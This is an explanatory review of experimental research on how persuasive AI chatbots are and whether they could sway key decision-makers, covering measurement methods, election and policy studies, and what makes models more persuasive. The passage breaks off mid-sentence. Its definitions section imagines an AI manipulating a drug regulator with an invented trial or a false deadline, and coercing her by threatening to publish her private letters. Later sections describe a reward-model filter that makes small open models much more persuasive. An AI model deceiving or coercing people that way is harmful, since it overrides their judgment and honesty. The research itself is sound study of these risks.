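# How persuasive AI systems are, and whether they could control key decision-makers

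## What is claimed about AI persuasion and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write and hold conversations. Since 2023, researchers have studied AI persuasion mainly through experiments in which they pay participants to talk with a model about a political or factual question and measure whether their opinions change. The results are relevant to elections, advertising and fraud. They are also relevant to whether people would stay in control of very capable AI systems, since a persuasive system could get people to do things it would otherwise have to do itself.

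In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". On 19 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that super-persuasive superintelligences were going to "one-shot" a great many people, and that he might be one of them. Tadepalli (2026) quotes both posts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and explains the fear behind them, that an AI unable to act in the world on its own could convince humans to act on its behalf.

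Altman's post predicts that AI will pass the human level in persuasion before it does in general intelligence. Musk's post is about how strong AI persuasion would be. "One-shotted" is gaming slang for dying from a single hit. Musk did not define the word or give an example, as EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) pointed out, but the natural reading is that one encounter would be enough. He also applied the word to himself, and he is a key decision-maker, meaning a person whose single decision has large consequences, such as a minister, a general, a regulator or the head of a large company. By October 2025, Altman's emphasis had shifted, and he worried more about accidental persuasion than an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

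Experiments can test Altman's forecast fairly directly by comparing models with human persuaders. Musk's forecast is much harder to test, partly because researchers can't recruit thousands of chief executives.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Take a medicines regulator who must decide whether to approve a new heart drug, and an AI system whose operator wants the approval.

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. For example, an AI system might send a drug regulator trial results and argue that the drug's benefits outweigh its side effects. The regulator can read the results herself and still reject the drug.

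Manipulation changes what someone believes or does by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. For example, an AI system might cite a trial that never took place, or give a regulator a false deadline late at night so that she signs a document without reading it.

Coercion uses threats or leverage to get someone to act, regardless of what they believe. For example, an AI system that has copies of a regulator's private letters could threaten to publish them unless she approves a drug. She may approve it while still believing it is dangerous.

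Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in the same way, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines coercion similarly, as changing the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. By contrast, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, defines persuasion as including both rational argument and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adopts this definition and excludes coercion from it. One publication may therefore count as persuasion what another calls manipulation.

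Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation either. Cohen (2025) finds in *An Elusive Concept* that the field still lacks a broad theory of it. If the system tells the regulator that she ought to feel guilty about patients who die waiting, whether that is manipulation may depend on whether delay really would be a serious wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses a similar case.

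A typical experiment records how far an opinion moved, but not whether true or invented claims moved it. Unless the researchers also check the persuader's claims, a measured "persuasive effect" may be part persuasion and part manipulation. These experiments do not measure coercion, which requires leverage, such as a secret or control over something the victim depends on. Conversational skill might help someone obtain leverage, but they would still need that leverage to make a threat.

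### How an experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders, and its design is a good example of the method. Its tests of political opinion work as follows.

1. The participant reads a statement of policy and answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The average is the starting attitude.
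2. Software assigns the participant by chance, at the moment of arrival, to a persuader or to a control group.
3. The participant and the persuader exchange typed messages for two to ten turns, a turn being one message from the participant and one reply. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.
4. The participant answers the same three questions again.
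5. The researchers compare the final ratings of the two groups, taking account of where each person started.

Some experiments replace the conversation with a static message, a fixed text that the participant reads without replying.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody thought to measure. A control group is needed because people who rate the same statement twice within 15 minutes often give two different numbers, whatever happens in between. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, meaning that the comparison group also had a conversation, in this case with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. This removes any effect of simply chatting with a machine, but some participants who have just heard a long case for a policy may still give the answer they guess would please. Re-surveying people months later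 is a partial check, because the wish to please should have worn off by then.

Dropouts can also inflate measured persuasion if people who dislike a persuader's arguments are more likely to quit. In these studies, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups. When the researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, the models were still more persuasive than the humans.

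All four experiments were preregistered, meaning that before collecting data, the researchers filed a dated public plan of what they would measure and how they would analyse it. Without such a plan, researchers with a dozen possible outcomes can report only the one that happened to come out well. The September 2026 follow-up, which tested how long the effects last, was not preregistered, so its results deserve a little more caution.

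The design also makes reach nearly complete, meaning that almost all participants in the results receive the message and pay attention to it. They have agreed to take part, they are paid, and the study drops those who fail an engagement check. A regulator with a full inbox may not open the message or pay attention to it.

### Three ways to state an effect

Most AI studies report a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between the group exposed to persuasion and the control group. If the control group ends at 52 and the other group at 60, the effect is 8 points. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and, after a chat with the barman, leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine. The average doesn't show how the shift was distributed, which matters for whether AI could control key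 decision-makers. An 8-point effect could mean that everyone shifted by 8 points, or that one person in ten shifted by 80 and the rest not at all.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers divide the difference between the groups by it. An 8-point effect is 0.32 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.5 if people already agree more closely and the standard deviation is 16. A large standardized effect can therefore reflect a narrow spread of opinion as well as a strong persuader.

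Neither number shows how well a message worked on the people it could still win. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as a vote, economists use the persuasion rate: the share of reachable people not already convinced who change their answer or action because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, write it, in per cent, as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T stands for the treatment group and C for the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action, eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would take the action without the message. When y0 is unknown, researchers usually use yC instead.

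Suppose a message reaches everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group, and that 50% of the treatment group then support a bill, compared with 40% of the control group. The persuasion rate is f = 100 × 0.10/1 × 1/0.60, or about 17%. Out of every hundred people, forty would have supported the bill anyway, and the message persuaded ten of the other sixty.

A small overall change can reflect a high persuasion rate if the message reached few people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a 1998 field experiment in New Haven, in which doorstep canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. The canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people they tried to reach, so the 2.4-point rise implies a persuasion rate of 15.6%, almost as high as for the imaginary bill. If the message about the bill reached only one person in fifty, the same 17% persuasion rate would raise support by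 0.2 points, which few polls could detect.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, set out weaknesses in the formula. It gives the true share of persuaded people when the message reaches the whole treatment group and nobody else, and puts nobody off. If the message about the bill won over fifteen people in every hundred but drove away five existing supporters, support would still rise by ten points and the formula would still give 17%, although the message had persuaded a quarter of the people who didn't already support the bill. Partial exposure can instead make the formula overstate the share. If the message reached only one person in ten, all of them opponents of the bill, and converted every one, the formula would give an impossible 167% with 40% support beforehand. DellaVigna and Gentzkow themselves say that the rate will vary with the message, the sender and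 the audience, so a rate from a survey panel cannot simply be applied to a minister's office.

### The advertising yardstick

An effect of 8 points is hard to interpret without a benchmark, and the usual one is campaign advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides some of the best evidence on how well such advertising works. It reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people, run over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, which tested 49 real advertisements. The control group watched a car insurance advertisement.

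On average, the political advertisements moved opinion of the targeted candidate by 0.049 points on a 1–5 scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. They moved intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people in and out of battleground states.

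Results from individual experiments varied widely around those averages. The largest positive weekly estimate was 0.432 scale points, nearly nine times the average, according to an *Errata* note that corrects eight figures in the paper without changing any conclusion. If journals had published only the weeks with striking results, advertising would look far more powerful than it is. The same caution applies to any single small study of a chatbot.

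This benchmark is also an imperfect match for AI conversations. A short video about two of the most famous people in the country has to shift opinions that voters have held for years. It is easier to persuade someone in a 14-minute conversation about a policy they have thought little about, so some of any gap between the two effects will come from differences in the task and the time spent.

### Four meanings of "ceiling"

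A ceiling is the largest effect that persuasion can reach. People who argue about whether AI persuasion has a ceiling often mean different limits.

One limit on measuring persuasion is the end of the response scale. A participant who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by 10 points at most, however good the argument. To avoid this problem, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) chose issues with moderate public support for the first round of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. How much the limit affects a study's results depends on which issues and people the study includes.

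Training models with more computing power brings diminishing returns in persuasiveness. In the same 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and a second gain of that size would take another tenfold increase. Further gains remain possible on this trend but become very expensive, though a change in training method can produce larger gains than the trend predicts.

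"Superhuman" suggests a third limit, the performance of the best human persuaders. This is only a benchmark, and frontier models passed it in typed conversation in 2026. It doesn't show how much larger an effect could get, since the best humans may be far below the maximum possible.

The last limit comes from the listener. A regulator who knows that a drug company wants approval can discount whatever the company chooses to show her. If she does this correctly, by the rules of probability, there is a mathematical cap on how often any message can persuade her, however eloquent it is. Real people follow these rules less closely. Hackenburg and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper that some theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but only evidence from real listeners can support that claim.

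## How far messages and conversations move opinions

### Written messages

In the first experiments, people read a short text, and the effects were small. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, both early OpenAI models, and others read one by a layperson. A control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing.

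The AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. The lay writers' messages raised it by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and neither difference between AI and human messages was statistically significant. In a third experiment, on a carbon tax and three other policies, the AI effect was about 3 points. Having a person choose the best of five AI messages may have increased the effect by 0.9 points over an unselected message, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

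About 94% of people who read the AI messages thought a human had written them. Compared with readers of the human messages, they rated the author as better informed, more logical and less angry, but also as less original and less likely to tell stories.

The AI messages worked best on people who already agreed. In an exploratory analysis, every extra 10 points of initial support added about half a point to the effect, so someone who started at 80 gained about 2.5 points more than someone who started at 30. Bai and colleagues found no such pattern for the human messages. The AI messages might suit a campaign that wants to firm up its supporters, but they would do less to change a particular opponent's mind than the average effects suggest.

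*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) searched for studies up to 22 May 2025 and pooled the results of the seven that met its criteria. These included 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that is an advantage of half a point, and probably no more than about 2 points.

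The results differed a lot from study to study. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the 12 comparisons reflects real differences rather than chance. This is unsurprising because the "human" side was a lay writer's text in some studies and a paid persuader or a campaign video in others. Two of the 12 comparisons measured how effective people judged a message to be, not whether it changed their minds.

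Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain the variation. In a statistical model that included topic, language model and format, AI did 0.49 standard deviations better against humans in conversation than in static messages, which would be a very large difference. But the model estimated six coefficients from only 12 data points, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. When they looked at format alone, the difference was 0.05 and could easily have been chance. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that AI and humans were about equally persuasive up to early 2025, but weak evidence about what conversation adds.

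### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was the first study to make conversation look much more persuasive than static text. Its participants were 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given each person's description and instructed to argue against it. The control group talked with the same model about something unrelated.

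Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. The 20% is relative to where people started, so someone who began at 80 would end at about 64. That 16-point drop is still several times the effect of the policy messages.

Some of that gap comes from differences between the tasks. A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, usually a false one, so a well-informed model can answer the believer's own evidence with better evidence. Support for a carbon tax depends partly on values, and good evidence exists on both sides. People who start near the top of the scale also have a lot of room to move down. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be very good at correcting false beliefs, but it doesn't show that the same model could instill them equally well.

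Chatbots might reduce conspiracy beliefs because people trust a machine to be neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and belief still fell when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. For health-related conspiracy theories, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* that being seen as AI made chatbots less persuasive, if anything. Both results suggest that the arguments themselves reduced belief.

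### Elections in three countries

Lin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with chatbots during real election campaigns in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates, and measured changes in attitudes and voting intentions. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. Waldron (2026) gives the main results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

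The US experiment involved more than 2,300 people two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which Waldron puts at roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him, slightly more than the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues measured for the average advertisement in 2016.

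The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. Among 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which David Rand, a senior author, called "shockingly large". The team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. According to PsyPost, support among proponents dropped considerably after the chatbot argued against legalisation.

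The effect was smallest in the US presidential race. PsyPost's account suggests that this is because voters have less entrenched identities in local and single-issue campaigns. How much voters already know probably matters too, because the chatbots relied heavily on factual claims and became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. By September 2024, few Americans can have had much left to learn about Trump. Mark Carney, by contrast, had entered electoral politics only weeks before the Canadian election, and Karol Nawrocki, one of the two leading candidates in Poland, had never held elected office. Few people in Massachusetts probably had firm views about psychedelics policy.

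This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because the three electorates differ in many other ways. A better test would have one chatbot promote well-known and little-known candidates to the same voters. If the explanation is right, chatbots may have less effect on key decision-makers, since a minister who has worked on a question for ten years has already heard most of the facts a chatbot could offer her.

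*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the election chatbots' impact as lasting. Hackenburg and colleagues give firmer numbers in their 2025 study of policy issues in the UK. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Political opinions therefore seem to drift back, at least partly, whereas the reductions in conspiracy beliefs lasted. The reason may be that people keep hearing the other side of a political argument but rarely encounter new evidence for a conspiracy theory they believe. That is a guess, and the studies also differ in their participants and models.

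### Whether talking back is what matters

A conversation usually takes longer than a static message and contains more text, so its larger effect could come from either the exchange itself or the extra argument.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to separate these. In May 2024 they ran two preregistered experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. The model always argued against the participant's own position, in one of four ways:

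- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the model asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to change

The effects did not increase in that order, contrary to what Argyle and colleagues had predicted. The four approaches generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the first three did about equally well. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no clear effect on attitudes toward immigration. It was the only approach in which the model offered no information or arguments of its own.

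This result can be reconciled with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found conversation 41% more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. In their UK study, those percentages corresponded to 2.9 and 3.6 points, which implies that the static messages had an effect of about 7 points. The same proportional gain on a 3-point effect would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues say that their design could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain of that size, though they would probably have detected a fixed gain of 3 points.

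The UK conversations were also longer, at nine minutes on average, while participants in the American experiments spent between a few seconds and a few minutes with the model. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the core argument that each participant received, and the summaries overlapped strongly across all four approaches. If conversation helps mainly by allowing more arguments, an experiment that keeps the arguments short and similar should find little benefit. This seems to be the best explanation of the two studies' results, though neither was designed to test it.

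Argyle and colleagues also asked whether people who had moved towards their opponents' position now saw those opponents as more reasonable. They mostly didn't, except with the two conversational approaches on schools, where tolerance was often part of the argument itself. The effect of a successful argument about one policy doesn't seem to spread far into someone's other attitudes, which makes it harder to go from changing one opinion to controlling a person.

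### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla, Le et al., 2025) reported that conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Chen, Kalla and Le later repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result. Their paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), reports two experiments on 19,145 people from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants.

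The first experiment, in August 2025, used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Conversations with the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition, which is lower than the out-of-state rate. A video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points. Conversations also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The human video for that issue failed to display, so Chen and colleagues took an estimate from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points. The immigration comparison is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk with a model.

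These numbers are much larger than those in the election studies, but they measure something different. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who expressed support as 1 and everyone else as 0, so a participant who went from indifference to mild agreement counted as a complete switch. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation as both 0.36 standard deviations and 21 points on a yes-or-no item. If the standard deviation were 25 points, 0.36 would be 9 points on a 0–100 scale. The effects in Chen and colleagues' experiments may therefore be about as large as those in Canada and Poland, rather than twice as large.

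The new models beat the videos, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to recent gains in general capability. That may be right, but the conversations had also become longer. The chatbots wrote a median of 281 words in the earlier study, 614 in August 2025 and 757 in the second experiment, in November 2025, while participants wrote slightly less than before. People who read more than twice as much argument may change their minds more often even if the model is no better at arguing, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also can't show that a chatbot would beat a human advocate who had the same amount of time.

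The second experiment tested four models on 6,157 people, with the model always arguing against the participant's existing view. The average effect across both issues and both directions was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Anthropic's model had also ranked first in August. These averages have wide margins of error, but the estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and the gap there between Claude (16.7 points) and Grok (10.7) is too large to attribute to chance.

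The ranking by developer depends on the instructions the models received. In half of the conversations, the model received a plain request to persuade, and in the other half it was told to persuade with information. With the plain request, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points, ahead of Claude with 17.4. With the information instructions, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0, the lowest score. The claim that Claude is the most persuasive model therefore rests on an average of two prompts, and someone who wanted to use a model for persuasion would try many more.

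Chen and colleagues then looked for differences in what the models wrote. With the plain request, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something outside the chat, such as calling their state representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. The appeals may not have caused the larger changes, because a model may ask for action mainly when someone is already starting to agree. Chen and colleagues also warn against a causal reading.

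All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. The effects ranged from 16.9 to 26.2 points among people who had opposed the policies, compared with 7.9 to 11.9 among people who had supported them. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were also more persuasive for Harris than for Trump, and the messages in Bai and colleagues' first two experiments, both for policies that American liberals tend to favour, worked better on Democrats. The models might be better at making liberal arguments, or conservatives who join paid online panels might be unusually open to them. The choice of issues might also explain the difference. Because people's prior views decided which side the model took, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

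Because everyone in the treatment group received the message, the persuasion rate among former opponents must be at least as high as the effect, or at least 17% to 26%, depending on the model. That is higher than the 15.6% for doorstep canvassing in New Haven, but the canvassers were getting people to vote, which takes more effort than changing a survey answer right after a conversation.

### What voice changes

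Most of this research uses typed text, although people who want to influence a minister or a chief executive would often rather speak to them. In 2024 OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was. According to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human audio clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. When OpenAI measured the effect of the AI conversations again a week later, it was only 0.8%.

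A much larger experiment followed in May and June 2025, when Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI system telephone about 4,300 American adults. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two topics and a caller that sounded like a man or a woman. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, whose results appeared in PNAS in 2026.

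The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that the calls lasted two to three minutes. Software transcribed what the participant said, passed it to GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. The model asked about the person's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, but the caller didn't say it was one.

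On average, the calls moved people towards the caller's side, more on defence than on aid to the poor. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference overall. Women tended to change their minds more than men, but researchers can't assign participants' sex at random, so some other difference between the two groups could be the reason.

Voices that clash with a stereotype may be an exception. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with expectations about women, and none for male voices. Another account of the published paper is more cautious and describes a small reduction in an exploratory analysis that needs further testing. The cautious account seems safer, since analyses of many small subgroups often find differences by chance.

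An advantage of using AI was that the model had the same instructions whatever its voice, whereas human callers with different voices usually also argue differently. But the experiment compared voices only with each other, not with text, so it can't show whether speaking is more persuasive than typing.

Short phone calls may persuade less than text chats if persuasion depends largely on how much argument a conversation contains. At an ordinary speaking rate of around 150 words a minute, a three-minute call has room for about 450 words from both sides together, while the median chatbot in Chen and colleagues' second experiment wrote 757 words by itself. The main benefit of calls may be that they can reach people who would never open a chat window, though a busy official can always hang up.

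The table lists the main results by date of data collection, except for the conspiracy study, which is placed by year of publication. The effects in Chen and colleagues' rows are changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they look larger than effects measured in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Year | Channel | Topic | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Static message | Smoking ban, assault weapons ban and four other policies | Bai and colleagues | 1.8 to 3.6 points on a 0–100 scale |
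| 2024 | Typed conversation | Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | Belief about 20% lower, relative to its starting level |
| 2024 | Static message and typed conversation | Immigration, politics in schools | Argyle and colleagues | About 2.5 to 4 points in general |
| 2024 | Typed conversation | US presidential election | Lin and colleagues | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
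| 2025 | Typed conversation | Canadian and Polish elections | Lin and colleagues | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| 2025 (May–June) | Telephone call | Spending on defence and on aid to the poor | Busby and colleagues | Opinions moved towards the caller's side; no overall difference between male and female voices |
| 2025 (August) | Typed conversation | College tuition for illegal immigrants | Chen and colleagues | 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a human video |
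| 2025 (August) | Typed conversation | Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | Chen and colleagues | 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for a human video |
| 2025 (November) | Typed conversation | Both of these issues, against the participant's own view | Chen and colleagues | 11.8 to 18.7 points, depending on the model |

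## What makes a model more persuasive, and where the gains flatten

The studies in the table differ in model, topic, instructions and length all at once, so comparing them can't show what made one chatbot more persuasive than another. The UK experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 are better suited to this because the researchers varied the possible causes within the same experiments and assigned participants to them at random. These causes, which they call levers, include the model's size, its further training, its instructions and what it is told about the listener.

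The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, with 19 models arguing for positions on 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100.

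### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model's initial training. The largest model used more than 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The average persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of compute:

effect = a + b × log10(compute)

The slope b was 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. This means each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, whatever the starting size, and each doubling adds about 0.5. Frontier models at the time moved opinion by 10.6 points. On this trend, a model with ten times their compute would move opinion by about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times their compute by about 13.8.

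This slope reflects both model size and differences in how developers finished training their models. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of open models the same conversational training, and among these the slope was 1.83. For example, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 50 times as much compute to train as the smallest, moved opinion by 8.7 points, while the smallest moved it by 5.2.

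Among models whose training the companies had finished themselves, the slope was only 0.32 and was not clearly different from zero. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 took about 12 times as much compute to train as GPT-4o, but it moved opinion by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8. This comparison is rough because the companies don't publish their compute, but it suggests that size explains little of the difference in persuasiveness between frontier models.

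### Post-training

Post-training is further training of a finished language model, in this case to make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods, both using conversations from their first experiment as training data.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. The researchers used it to train two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This made the models 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

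A reward model is a second model that predicts how well a reply will work. Hackenburg and colleagues made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the listener would change their mind. They then used it as a filter at every turn:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model drafts at least 12 different replies.
3. The reward model scores each draft in light of the conversation so far.
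4. The participant sees only the draft with the highest score.

This added 2.3 points to the Llama models' effect, which was 7.3 points without it. The smallest Llama model gained the most, rising from 5.9 to 9.0 points, the 51% increase reported in the paper's abstract. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6 points), a far larger model. Anyone can download a model of this size and run it on modest hardware, so safeguards on the big companies' models would not stop someone from building a persuasive model this way.

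The gain was much smaller for models companies had already post-trained, at 0.6 points on a base of 9.8, or about 6%. The 51% is therefore the best case, and it came from a weak model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, so the filter has less to choose between. All the drafts in a conversation also followed the same persuasion strategy, so the filter could not replace a story with a statistic. These limits apply to this method, and training a frontier model directly to persuade might achieve more.

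Two versions of GPT-4o provide better evidence that post-training can make a model more persuasive. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions are probably the same size but differ in their post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, getting the same gain from size would take about 160 times as much compute. Outsiders can't tell which change in the training was responsible.

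### Instructions

Each conversation used one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described a strategy from research or political practice, and the last described all six strategies and let the model choose among them. The table gives each prompt's gain over the basic one. It also gives the number of claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment, which tested only frontier models.

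| Prompt | What it asked for | Gain, all experiments | Gain, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Any mix of the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Rhetoric from UK parliamentary debates | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Evidence that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
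| Basic | No particular strategy | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and narratives | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the listener's own values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening at length before arguing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3 points. Psychological strategies did no better than the basic prompt, and two did worse. This fits the American experiments in which Argyle and colleagues found little or no effect from a motivational interview that offered no information. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such strategies may work less well when a machine uses them, for instance if people doubt its empathy. A human canvasser might still gain more than a machine from listening well.

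### Claim density

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think it explains much of the other factors' effect on persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested, and 75% among the companies' own models. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts seem reliable because they closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

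The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but was 2 points less persuasive. It was also less persuasive than the basic prompt, which produced about a third as many claims. Claims about what other people think may be weaker reasons than claims about what a policy would do.

Extra claims don't explain much of the reward model's gain either. With it, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. The rest must have come from something else, such as better choices about which claims to make or when.

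Extra claims may also bring diminishing returns. In the second round of conversations in the first experiment, which used GPT-4o, the information prompt produced about 6 more claims than the basic prompt and raised persuasion by 2.7 points. In the third experiment, it produced about 17 more claims but raised persuasion by only 2.8 points. The two experiments used different sets of models, so the comparison is imperfect.

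The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the claims, and a prompt that asks for facts can also change the tone, length and structure of the replies. A better test would limit how much a model can write without changing its instructions. The 2026 test that slowed an AI to human speed comes closer to this.

### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the models claimed was true. About 81% of claims scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy, the threshold that Hackenburg and colleagues used for counting a claim as accurate. The automated scores agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers. But the changes that did most for persuasion tended to make the models less accurate:

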